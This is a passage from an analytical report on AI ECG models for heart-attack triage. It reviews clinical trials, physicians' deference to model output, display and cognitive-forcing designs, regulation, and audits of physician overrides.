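Reader studies often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which summarises performance across every possible cutoff, but a physician's triage decision about whether to call the catheterisation team uses only one.

*From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes a test of an early version of Queen of Hearts on 2,222 patients. The model's AUC was 0.938, compared with 0.843 for ECG specialists. At its main cutoff, the model found 80.6% of occlusions, compared with 73.0% for the specialists, but its specificity was lower (93.7% versus 95.7%).

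Much of the AUC gap arises because the model's AUC is calculated across all its cutoffs, while the specialists, like the physician reviewers in the 2023 OMI study, answered only yes or no. If the model were also scored on yes-or-no answers at its main cutoff, its AUC would be 0.872, and the gap would shrink from 0.095 to 0.029.

The AUC also doesn't show how many additional false alarms come with each extra occlusion detected. In that test, 21.6% of patient contacts involved an occlusion, and the model raised about one more false alarm than the specialists for each extra occlusion it found. If only 1.9% of patients had an occlusion, as in the Swedish emergency departments, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 14 more false alarms for each extra occlusion, and neither AUC would change.

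## Trials of ECG models in working emergency departments

A few hospitals have shown an ECG model's output to clinicians treating patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a systematic review, found only 11 prospective trials of ECG models for any purpose. Chen and colleagues judge that STEMI triage and screening for a weakly pumping heart are the two most advanced uses, while OMI detection is still mostly at the validation stage. The emergency trials mainly measured time to treatment and patient outcomes, and recorded much less about what clinicians did with the output.

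### STEMI alarms in Taiwan

ARISE, the largest completed trial of STEMI detection, covered 43,234 emergency patients and inpatients who had an ECG. Lin and colleagues ran it at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei and published it in 2024. They randomised dates rather than individual patients. On alarm dates, a model read each ECG and sent any probable STEMI to both the front-line physician and the on-duty cardiologist, according to MDedge's *AI-ECG gets STEMI patients to cath lab sooner* (2023). On the other dates, front-line physicians had a printed reading from Philips software and decided themselves whether to call a cardiologist, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence-assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door-to-balloon time in patients*.

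The main outcome was door-to-balloon time, the time from a patient's arrival until a balloon opens the artery. Among emergency patients with STEMI, the median was 82 minutes on alarm dates and 96 minutes on other dates (P = 0.002). Only 145 patients in the trial, about one in 300, had a STEMI, 77 on alarm dates and 68 on other dates, so the comparison depends on a small share of the patients.

The patients with the longest times seem to have benefited most from the alarms. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports an interquartile range of 62.5 to 89.5 minutes with alarms and 78 to 137 minutes without. The lower quartile and the median fell by about 15 minutes, while the upper quartile fell by nearly 48. One plausible reason is that the alarm flagged STEMIs that the front-line physician would have recognised late.

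ARISE, however, combined a better reading of the ECG with an alarm sent directly to the cardiologist. On dates without the alarm, the cardiologist heard about a patient only after the front-line physician had decided to call. Sending the Philips reading directly to the cardiologist might have saved some of the same time, although it would probably have caused more false alarms.

MDedge reports one result that more directly reflects clinicians' behaviour. Among patients with a clinically suspected STEMI, 6.5% did not go on to angiography on alarm dates, compared with 15.8% on other dates (odds ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.94). The percentages are consistent with physicians having become better at deciding which patients to suspect of having a STEMI, but also with physicians no longer questioning their suspicions once the model agreed.

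The model was also wrong too rarely for the trial to show much about how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Chen and colleagues report a sensitivity and positive predictive value of 89.5% each. If both figures held on alarm dates, the model flagged about 69 of the 77 STEMIs, missed about eight and raised about eight false alarms. Clinicians would then have seen a wrong output in only about 16 cases in a trial of more than 43,000 patients. Any omission errors would show up as longer waits for the missed patients.

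*AI Applications in Electrocardiography* also suggests that the more consistent treatment times contributed to fewer cardiac deaths (odds ratio 0.73, P = 0.029). That explanation doesn't work, because many of the deaths must have been among patients without a STEMI, whom faster artery opening could not have helped. An odds ratio of 0.73 reaches that P value only with roughly 200 or more cardiac deaths, and the trial had only 145 patients with STEMI. Among those patients, 2 Minute Medicine reports no significant difference in ejection fraction (how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat), blood markers of heart damage or length of stay. With so few STEMI patients, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

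The trial took place at one hospital, and *AI Applications in Electrocardiography* notes that the analysis was not by intention to treat, meaning that it did not compare all patients in their assigned groups. ACC's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) lists the trial as blinded, whereas 2 Minute Medicine says the cardiologists knew which group their patients were in. ACC's page covers the first conference presentation, which had a different primary outcome, the time from ECG to arrival in the catheterisation laboratory (43.3 minutes against 52.3). The figure "nine minutes faster" comes from that earlier result.

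Chin Lin, first author of the 2024 paper, now leads another randomised trial of an ECG model in emergency patients. According to the trial's listing on Syfrah, three Taiwanese hospitals are recruiting and there is no blinding. More hospitals would address one weakness of ARISE, but the new trial will provide little evidence about deference unless it also records how physicians respond to the model.

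### Alerts about the risk of death

Another Taiwanese trial from 2024 by Lin and colleagues tested alerts about patients whose ECG suggested a high risk of death. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, reports that 0.2% of these high-risk patients died of cardiac causes with the alerts and 2.4% without them. It adds that several of the trial's authors declared a financial interest in the system.

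A twelvefold difference is very large for an alert. In two groups of 500 patients, those rates would mean one death versus 12, so a few more or fewer deaths would change the ratio a lot. Death from any cause within 90 days, the trial's main outcome, was also significantly less common with the alerts. That result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how doctors classify each death.

This alert also requires more of the physician than a STEMI alarm does. A STEMI alarm identifies a condition with a standard emergency treatment, so a physician can defer to it by calling the catheterisation team. A warning that a patient may die doesn't specify a cause or a treatment, so the physician has to look for the problem or at least arrange closer monitoring. The alerts seem to have saved lives, so some physicians probably did investigate further, but mortality figures can't show whether they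 searched carefully for the cause or routinely transferred patients to intensive care. Records of the tests, treatments and transfers that followed each alert would help, particularly if compared with the same records for high-risk patients whose physicians saw no alert.

### Alternating days in Busan

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,524 patients with symptoms of heart disease at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. On AI days, physicians saw the output of a commercial model called ECG Buddy immediately after each ECG. On physician days, the model still ran, but its output stayed hidden until the physician had documented a reading.

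The main accuracy comparison is based on 118 ECGs, all from physician days.

| | Physicians alone | Model alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| STEMIs found, of 60 | 41 (68.3%) | 58 (96.7%) |
| Patients without STEMI correctly cleared, of 58 | 49 (84.5%) | 44 (75.9%) |

Like the retrospective studies in the last section, these figures compare physicians with the model, and they don't measure how accurate physicians were when they could see its output. The published P values are also inconsistent with the counts. For the difference in sensitivity, a paired test gives a P value below 0.001 rather than the published 0.027, and for specificity, an exact paired test gives at least 0.06 rather than 0.018. The evidence that the model finds more STEMIs is therefore stronger than the paper suggests, but its extra false alarms could be due to chance.

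Another table in the paper appears to report physicians' accuracy with the model's output in view, but its "AI-Days" column probably describes the model again. The table gives a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 84.6% for "Physician-Days", and 97.9% and 76.9% for "AI-Days". Choi and colleagues write in their discussion that sensitivity increased on the days when physicians saw the output. However, their methods describe this analysis as a comparison between clinicians and the model, and the AI-day figures are within about one percentage point of the model's own. If the column does describe physicians who saw the output, they matched the model's performance almost exactly, including its extra false alarms, which would suggest nearly complete deference.

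On physician days, physicians first read each ECG unaided, and the researchers released the model's output afterwards. If the researchers had then asked for a second reading, they could have calculated how often physicians changed their reading to match correct and incorrect advice. The released output could also have influenced treatment on physician days, which would make the difference between the two kinds of day smaller.

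Average door-to-balloon time was 40.0 minutes on AI days and 47.3 on physician days (P = 0.001). The gap was widest for patients with atypical symptoms, such as stomach pain or dizziness, whose average time to treatment was 42.3 minutes on AI days and 57.1 on physician days. For patients with typical symptoms, the averages were 40.1 and 43.4 minutes. One would expect this pattern if the alerts mostly helped when physicians had little other reason to suspect a heart attack.

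Choi and colleagues alternated AI days with physician days instead of randomising them, and the patients differed. On AI days, 43.5% of patients were in the most urgent triage class, compared with 36.7% on physician days. Patients on AI days also had fewer other illnesses, and fewer of them were women (48.3% against 63.1%). The most urgent patients usually get faster treatment anyway. The researchers planned to adjust for such differences, but the published times are unadjusted averages.

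More patients had a procedure to open an artery on AI days than on non-AI days (57.6% against 51.2%), and more went home from the emergency department (39.2% against 26.3%). Physicians following both positive and negative outputs would explain this pattern, but so could a different mix of patients. The higher discharge rate is a concern because a patient sent home after a falsely reassuring output might not seek care again until much later, possibly at another hospital. In-hospital death rates were about 17% on both kinds of day, but they would not capture this harm.

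The counts also raise doubts about the data. On AI days, 439 patients had an artery-opening procedure but only 398 were admitted. Both figures can be right only if at least 41 of the treated patients died in the emergency department, moved to another hospital or went home without admission. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how many consultations, angiograms or extra tests the alerts triggered, so the study can't show how physicians used the alerts.

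### DIFOCCULT-3: a model inside a new approach

DIFOCCULT-3, the trial most relevant to OMI scores, tests whether treating patients based on suspected occlusion instead of the STEMI criteria reduces deaths and hospital readmissions from any cause over one year. In *A Diagnostic Paradigm Shift in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, Aslanger, Aggül and colleagues (2025) describe AI as a supporting part of the occlusion-based approach.

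The trial began in October 2024 at 18 Turkish centres. Its ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI*, lists it as active but no longer recruiting. The investigators expected one-year results in 2026 but don't appear to have published them by early December.

Each centre has two groups of interventional cardiologists, one following the OMI approach and the other the STEMI approach, and whichever group is on duty treats the patient. The investigators didn't ask the same cardiologists to use both, because a cardiologist trained to recognise an occlusion could not ethically delay treatment after finding one.

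On OMI days, the first clinician to see the patient photographs the ECG with a phone app running the Queen of Hearts model, which displays "OMI" or "Not-OMI". If the result is "OMI", the clinician is supposed to promptly contact the interventional cardiologist, who makes the final decision. On STEMI days, the app displays only an instruction to continue with usual care. To stop clinicians from getting a reading elsewhere, the company disables its commercial app on devices at network addresses that use both versions. The researchers also exclude patients whose ECGs appear in the company's records.

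The app is only one difference between the two kinds of day. On OMI days, physicians also search the ECG themselves for subtle signs and can diagnose an occlusion from persistent typical pain, an ultrasound of the heart or a very high first troponin. Most importantly, they can send a patient without ST elevation for immediate treatment. Any of these changes could improve outcomes, even if the app contributed nothing.

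Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025) states that, in the trial's early results, patients with an occlusion but no typical ST elevation had their artery opened nearly five hours sooner after the ECG under the OMI approach. Much of that gain follows from the treatment rules. On STEMI days, most of these patients have medication first and angiography later. On OMI days, they go to the catheterisation laboratory as soon as someone recognises the occlusion, whether that person used the app, an ultrasound or their own reading of the ECG.

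The investigators' subgroup analysis, *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggül, 2026), is more informative. It covers 4,089 of the 6,007 enrolled patients, all without diagnostic ST elevation. The OMI approach identified 63.7% of the occlusions, with a specificity of 79.9%. On STEMI days, the existing "high-risk" criteria for urgent angiography identified 7.1%, with a specificity of 96.4%.

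The gain in sensitivity is very large, but the number of false alarms is uncertain. The abstract states that the OMI approach reclassified 1,115 of 2,195 patients (46.2%) as needing urgent treatment, but 1,115 would be 50.8%, and 46.2% would be about 1,015 patients. Based on the abstract's other counts, specificity would be 67% if 1,115 is correct and 78% if 46.2% is correct. Either way, the approach would raise many more false alarms per occlusion among unselected patients with chest pain, because the patients without ST elevation in this trial had already been diagnosed with a heart attack and more than half of them had an occlusion.

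These results come from physicians and the app working together in live care, which is rare for OMI. However, Aslanger and Aggül don't report the accuracy of the app alone or of OMI-trained physicians without it. A third group of cardiologists who followed the OMI approach without the app would have been the simplest way to separate the effects of the app and the approach. Comparing this group with the OMI group would have shown what the app added, and comparing it with the STEMI group would have shown the effect of the approach.

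The trial's records could still provide some evidence about reliance on the app. Study forms record why each patient went to the catheterisation laboratory, and the app also reads the STEMI-day ECGs later. Researchers could count how often cardiologists on OMI days went ahead with catheterisation after a "Not-OMI" result or declined it after an "OMI" result, and how often these decisions were right. The researchers would not know what the cardiologists would have decided without the app.

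One planned comparison covers patients who had an OMI but didn't meet the STEMI criteria, and the trial selects these patients differently in its two groups. On OMI days, patients enter this subgroup if clinicians diagnose an OMI, and the clinicians can use ultrasound and their impression of the patient. On STEMI days, patients enter it if the app later reads their ECG as an OMI, or if they have ongoing pain and a very high first troponin. Any difference in outcomes between the two subgroups could partly reflect how patients were selected.

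### Measuring the alerts that clinicians ignore

The EAGLE trial tested an ECG model for screening, not emergency triage. Yao and colleagues randomised 120 US care teams, with 22,641 patients, and alerted half the teams when a patient's ECG suggested the heart was pumping weakly. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that the teams with alerts diagnosed the condition significantly more often.

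At least some clinicians must therefore have acted on the alerts. Clinicians usually confirm the diagnosis with an ultrasound of the heart, and hospitals record every ultrasound. Researchers can count the flagged patients who never had one, which makes under-reliance easier to measure than with a STEMI alarm. They also need to know why each patient wasn't tested, because some of these decisions will be sensible, for example if the patient had a recent scan or is too ill to benefit from treatment.

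The count needs a comparison group too. Suppose 60 of every 100 flagged patients have an ultrasound when clinicians see the alert, and 45 would have had one without it. The apparent follow-up rate is 60%, but the alert changed the decision for a net 15 patients, and 40 still had no test. Running the model for the other teams without showing them the alerts would provide the figure of 45. The same method would work for an OMI score if the expected response were a repeat ECG within 15 minutes.

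### Why a faster time doesn't show checking

Cardiologists who defer to a model can achieve shorter door-to-balloon times than those who check its alarms. In ARISE, a cardiologist who called the catheterization team after every alarm without reading the ECG would have been right almost nine times in ten and would have saved the reading time. Deferring to a false alarm can send a healthy patient for unnecessary angiography, but this doesn't affect the average door-to-balloon time, which includes only patients who have an artery opened.

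The average can also hide omission errors. In this invented trial, each group has 100 patients with STEMI, and the model misses 10 of them.

| Patients with STEMI | Number in each group | Average time without alarms | Average time with alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 90 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Missed by the model | 10 | 130 minutes | 170 minutes |
| All | 100 | 94 minutes | 85.4 minutes |

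The trial would correctly report that alarms saved almost nine minutes, but the 10 patients whom the model missed waited 40 minutes longer because clinicians took the absence of an alarm as reassurance. To detect this delay, the researchers would have to run the model in both groups and hide its output in one, as Choi and colleagues did on physician days. They could then compare the missed patients across the two groups, since these patients were harder to diagnose in both.

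Real trials will rarely have enough of these patients. At ARISE's rate of STEMI and with its model's sensitivity, the alarm group would need about 280,000 patients to include 100 whom the model missed. A trial of ordinary size could instead record more about each decision:

- The time when the alarm arrived, when the clinician opened the tracing and when they called the team. A clinician who called before anyone had opened the tracing almost certainly deferred.
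- What clinicians did after each false alarm, including activations they later cancelled and the finding that changed their minds.
- A quick reading from the clinician before the output appears, for a random sample of ECGs. This would identify the patients for whom the model changed the decision.

Asking clinicians for an early reading can change their behaviour, so the researchers should also compare the sampled ECGs with the rest. If decisions are noticeably more accurate when clinicians have to commit to a reading first, some clinicians probably don't check the tracing otherwise.

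## Choosing when and how clinicians see the score

A hospital could ask physicians to record an early reading of every ECG, instead of a sample, and hide the score until they do. Designers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most.

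### A reading before the score

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the model's opinion before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google, then saw the model's opinion and could revise their answers.

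Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's output first and 82% when they answered first. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the output, though some of their later gain may come from looking at the case twice. The three-point gap could be due to chance, since the trial had enough participants to detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a treatment decision, the group that saw the output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

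The clinicians in Siena who saw ECG advice from the start also did better than those who answered before seeing it. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who answered first were four percentage points more accurate when the advice was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are too small and noisy for that figure to be precise, but there is little evidence that answering first makes decisions more accurate on average.

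Having physicians answer first makes it possible to measure harm from the model's opinion. Among the physicians who did so, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 12 (about 8% of cases). The equivalent harm can't be counted in the other group, because those physicians gave no first answer to compare against.

The order can affect the model too. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and found that the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it worked first. They had told the model to disregard those answers. An ECG model that receives only the waveform can't copy the physician, but a system that also reads the physician's notes might, and its agreement would be much less useful as a second opinion.

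Answering first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, but chance could explain the difference. When the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. However, the physicians in the study had to write out several diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, whereas an emergency physician could record an ECG reading with one tap.

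The ACC/AHA target allows ten minutes for recording and interpreting the ECG, and the physician has to read the tracing in that time anyway. Even a 30-second delay would matter little. If the relative risk of death rises evenly by 7.5% for each half hour of delay, 30 seconds adds about 0.1%.

The wait for a physician is a bigger problem. If the only senior physician is busy with a resuscitation for eight minutes, a high score withheld until they read the tracing stays hidden all that time. The software should therefore release a positive result automatically after a minute or two, even if no one has read the tracing.

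### Withholding uncertain scores

Another option, called selective prediction, is to hide the outputs that are most likely to be wrong and tell the clinician that the model is abstaining. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians from nine US states, using cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

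Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model's help. The model showed all its predictions to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, a filter replaced the predictions it marked as potentially harmful with a message that the model "defers to you". The table shows the results for the marked predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

| Measure | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
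|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians missed about as many conditions when the model abstained as when it gave wrong advice, and significantly more than when they worked alone. Their overall accuracy when the model abstained was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% they achieved alone. The main analysis didn't test the 55% against the 50%.

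The cases without the model always came first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the rise in missed treatment. But the filter was far better than a real one could be. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. Without those diagnoses, a real filter would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones.

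Clinicians may have taken "defers to you" to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they all had to confirm before continuing that an abstention gave no opinion either way. Or the conditions still on display may have drawn their attention away from the hidden one. That couldn't happen with a single OMI score, and Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which hiding a model's only output did reduce the harm from its errors. The effect on ECG triage might therefore be smaller, but if a physician does read a blank as reassurance, the result is a missed occlusion.

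Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had used one before, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher with abstention than without the model, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so the result doesn't show that training would solve the problem.

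Another, simpler objection to withholding uncertain results from an OMI score is that they are informative. The counts from the Swedish test of Queen of Hearts are enough to split the patients into three bands.

| Score | Patients | With an occlusion | Share with an occlusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 0.5 | 480 | 243 | 51% |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 638 | 57 | 9% |
| Below 0.05 | 23,393 | 167 | 0.7% |

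Patients in the middle band were nearly five times as likely to have an occlusion as the average patient. Knowing this would give a physician good reason to repeat the ECG within minutes, but a blank would not. Abstaining would also leave most of the false reassurance in place, because 167 of the 224 occlusions that the model missed at its usual cutoff scored below 0.05, where a filter based on the score alone would not abstain.

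### Number, class, alert or list

A number gives the most information, but a physician may mistake a score of 0.93 for a 93% chance of occlusion. A hospital that displays a number should show the share of similar patients who turned out to have an occlusion, preferably at comparable hospitals.

Three classes avoid most of this problem and keep the middle band. Each class can also be paired with an action, such as "call cardiology" or "repeat the ECG in 15 minutes". The drawback is that the label "low" is too reassuring for a class that contained 167 of the 467 Swedish occlusions, even though fewer than 1% of its patients had an occlusion.

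An alert-only display does not show negative results. This suits Queen of Hearts in particular, because under Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use*, US clinicians should not modify standard care in response to a negative output. Showing that output can therefore do little good, and it may lead a tired physician to stop looking. Clinicians will still learn that no alert means a negative result, so an alert-only display can reduce omission errors but not eliminate them. It also needs a small sign that the analysis ran, since otherwise a failed upload looks the same as a negative result.

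A list of candidate diagnoses lets the physician compare each one with the tracing, although the evidence from Brno that a list helps is weak. An OMI model assesses only OMI, but its alert could include the main harmless explanations for a similar tracing, such as early repolarisation or pericarditis, and the signs of each. Nobody seems to have tested this for an OMI score. The alert could also mark the relevant leads, though explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch wrong advice.

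*A decision support system and rule-based algorithm* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that takes the clinician through the tracing in steps. The clinician records what they see at each step, and the software uses those findings to suggest diagnoses. In a trial with 375 readings, accuracy was 8.7% higher with the tool than with the usual approach, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.19).

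This tool gives advice only after the clinician has examined the ECG, which makes it the strictest kind of cognitive forcing. But the advice is based only on what the clinician reports, so if a physician overlooks a slightly bulky T wave, the advice won't reflect it. An OMI model is most useful on tracings with such subtle findings, so the stepwise approach would lose much of the model's value. The approach could work better for training readers, or for ECGs that can wait.

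### Letting a machine's "normal" replace the physician

Reading ECGs from the waiting room constantly interrupts emergency physicians, so some departments would like to show them only the tracings that the software calls abnormal. Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017) examined this idea at a North Carolina hospital in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*. The software called 222 of 855 triage ECGs normal. A cardiologist disagreed with 13 of these. Two emergency physicians reviewed the 13, and one of them thought that one tracing would have changed the patient's care at triage. The negative predictive value was 99%, with a confidence interval of 97% to 99%.

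Skipping those 222 ECGs would have removed about a quarter of the interruptions, which would help in a crowded department. The safety evidence is weaker than the 99% negative predictive value suggests. The lower end of the confidence interval allows for three significant errors in every 100 "normal" tracings, and any negative predictive value looks high when occlusions are rare. The study also compared the software with physicians' readings of the same tracings, not with angiography, so an occlusion that both missed would have counted as a correct "normal".

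Other researchers have started instead with patients who had a blocked artery. McLaren, Meyers and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven years of emergency activations and described patients whose first ECG the software had labelled normal. Karim and Helseth's study of occlusions on "normal" tracings is further evidence that such patients exist. These studies show that a "normal" label can be wrong for the patients who most need treatment, but they can't show how often it is wrong, because they leave out the many patients whose ECG really was normal.

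When a physician reads every ECG, a patient with an occlusion goes unnoticed only if the software and the physician both miss it. Suppose the software labels 10 of 100 occlusions normal, and a physician who read those 10 tracings would recognise 4. Six patients would then go unnoticed, compared with all 10 if the physician skips the tracings labelled normal. Skipping them builds deference into the workflow, because physicians can't disagree with a label on a tracing they never see. The department also loses the unaided readings that would have revealed the software's misses.

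Skipping physician review of low-scoring ECGs could still be unsafe with a better model. If the Swedish hospitals had skipped review for every score below 0.05, they would have avoided 95% of the reading, but 36% of the occlusions would have been among the unread ECGs. Physicians would have missed some of those anyway, but not the ones with visible ST elevation. A safer way to reduce interruptions is to have someone read the ECGs flagged as abnormal first and the others within ten minutes.

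### What regulators require

In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the FDA had granted Queen of Hearts De Novo authorisation, a route for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. The decision creates a device classification, which could give companies such as Intellicardio an existing device to compare their own models with. De Novo decisions usually come with "special controls", conditions that every device in the new class must meet. The company lists none in its announcement, so a hospital would need to check the FDA's order for them before buying.

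According to Powerful Medical, the US indications limit the model to patients aged 22 or over with symptoms that suggest an acute coronary syndrome. It is intended for patients whose first ECG has already been interpreted as low or indeterminate risk. Clinicians should not base a treatment decision on the output alone, and a qualified cardiology specialist should review the findings.

These conditions require an interpretation before the model is used, although the indications don't specify that a physician must make it or that the score must stay hidden until then. A negative output can't justify skipping a physician's review. It also can't justify cancelling an activation, because that would change standard care in response to a negative result.

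Yet preventing false activations is a large part of the case for the model. The announcement cites "up to fivefold fewer false positives", roughly the ratio found in the US study of patients who had already triggered an activation. Most of those patients would fall outside the US indications. A hospital that follows the indications can expect the model to find more occlusions, but also to add some false alarms and prevent few.

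The European indications are broader. Health professionals trained in ECG interpretation may use the OMI model for adults with symptoms of an acute coronary syndrome, before or in hospital, and should treat the result as advice only. Powerful Medical warns in its instructions that a negative result does not rule out a cardiovascular event, and that the model detects only heart attacks in which a lesion blocks the artery or limits its flow.

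US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a signal such as an ECG, so an OMI model is a regulated device even if clinicians can review the basis for its output. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the user has too little time to consider other information. An OMI alert gives a single answer, and it usually reaches clinicians when they are short of time. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, but the exclusion for signals is in the statute, which guidance can't change.

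Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, which is the case for most diagnostic software. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

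Article 14 requires awareness, but not an unaided reading or any evidence that clinicians catch the system's errors. Clinicians who are aware of a system's limits can still make mistakes when using it. Jabbour's clinicians had confirmed in writing that an abstention was not an opinion, and they still missed more conditions. Everett's physicians knew that the model could be wrong, and some still changed better answers to worse ones. A hospital could satisfy the wording with a training slide, so compliance isn't evidence that its staff check the tracing.

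### A choice for one emergency department

Suppose a US emergency department sees 10,000 patients with chest pain a year. One senior physician on each shift reads the ECGs, and a cardiologist is on call. The department has bought the Queen of Hearts model. At the Swedish rates, about 190 of these patients would have an occlusion. The model would send about 196 alerts, or nearly four a week. Of these, 99 would be correct, and the model would miss the other 91 occlusions. The numbers would probably be higher if local ambulances bring patients with recognised STEMIs to the department instead of taking them straight to the catheterisation laboratory.

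The physician should read every ECG and record one of three answers before seeing the model's result: call the team, unsure, or no sign of an occlusion. If the physician chooses to call the team, the call goes out at once and the model's result cannot cancel it. This first copy of the ECG should omit the machine's own printed interpretation so that the physician reads it unaided. If the extra tap to record an answer takes five seconds, it will take up about 14 hours of physicians' time a year across the department.

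Asking physicians to read the ECG before they see the result keeps them from cutting the reading short when there is no alert. This matters because the model misses nearly half of the occlusions, though the evidence on accuracy, if anything, favours showing the result immediately. People who read first tend to cling to their first answer, but the department can limit this by sending each alert to the cardiologist as well as the physician. The cardiologist has no earlier answer to defend, and the US indications call for a specialist's review anyway. While the cardiologist looks at the tracing, the physician repeats the ECG and examines the patient again.

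A positive result should appear after two minutes even if nobody has read the ECG. Under the earlier assumption about delay, a two-minute wait raises the relative risk of death by about 0.5% for a patient with an occlusion. This is small compared with the harm of leaving the alert hidden while the physician is busy elsewhere.

The department should show only alerts and label the remaining tracings "ECG analysed". An intermediate class would be better in principle. At the Swedish rates, it would prompt about 260 repeat ECGs a year, or five a week, in a group that included 23 occlusions. The department should ask the manufacturer to add this class rather than create its own, because the cutoff is part of the authorised device. Until one is available, clinicians should manage patients without an alert as they did before the model was introduced, repeating the ECG if the pain persists and testing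 troponin on schedule.

An ambulance service whose crews have little training in recognising an occlusion without ST elevation might reasonably show the alert immediately instead, and send the tracing to a physician who reads it before seeing the result. A first reading by these crews adds less information, and a crew that has written "no sign" may be slower to act on an alert.

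## Auditing deference after deployment

Once an emergency department starts using a risk score, someone has to find out whether its physicians still check the tracing. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of machine outputs that clinicians change or act against. Many hospitals don't measure this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals did any monitoring after implementation in 2024.

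### What an override rate can show

The largest set of ECG overrides comes from a Los Angeles hospital. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* compared the automated reading with the physician's final report for 159,630 ECGs recorded between 2011 and 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the readings. The rate was 24.7% among physicians with less than 15 years of experience, 41.5% among those with 16 to 23 years, and 28.4% among those with over 36 years.

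The least experienced physicians accepted the most readings, as one would expect if they deferred more. But acceptance didn't fall steadily with experience, and eight physicians read about half of the ECGs, so the habits of a few people may explain much of the pattern.

Without a reference diagnosis, an override rate of about 30% doesn't show whether physicians checked the readings very well or not at all. Suppose 300 of 1,000 printed readings are wrong. One group of physicians changes exactly those 300. Another group changes 300 readings at random, which corrects at most 90 errors, makes up to 210 correct readings wrong and leaves at least 210 errors in place. Both groups have an override rate of 30%. The Los Angeles researchers also counted any difference in wording as a change, so rephrasing a sentence counted as much as deleting a diagnosis of heart attack.

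The rate at which physicians corrected the software fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023, while the hospital updated the software several times. The decline could have occurred because the software improved or because physicians stopped checking its output.

Physicians deleted terms related to ischaemia 7,290 times and added them only 869 times, so they added one to at most 0.5% of all reports. This pattern could come from omission errors, in which a physician trusts a reassuring reading and adds nothing to it, or from software that reports too many old heart attacks. The counts show that the published deletion rates, such as 44.6% for "anterior infarct", cover only reports in which the physician changed something, so the rates across all reports must be lower.

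For an OMI alert, the ideal override rate is well above zero. At the Swedish rates, the department in the last section would receive 196 alerts a year, 97 of them false. A physician with perfect judgement would override only the false alerts, which are 49% of the total. A physician who dismissed every second alert without looking would have about the same override rate.

### Studies that had a reference diagnosis

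In the Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, experts reread the ECGs of 988 primary-care patients whom software had diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or flutter. The software was wrong in 89 patients (9%). Physicians failed to correct 36 of these errors (about 40%) and wrongly started 12 patients on anticoagulants. None of the 12 had a recorded major bleed.

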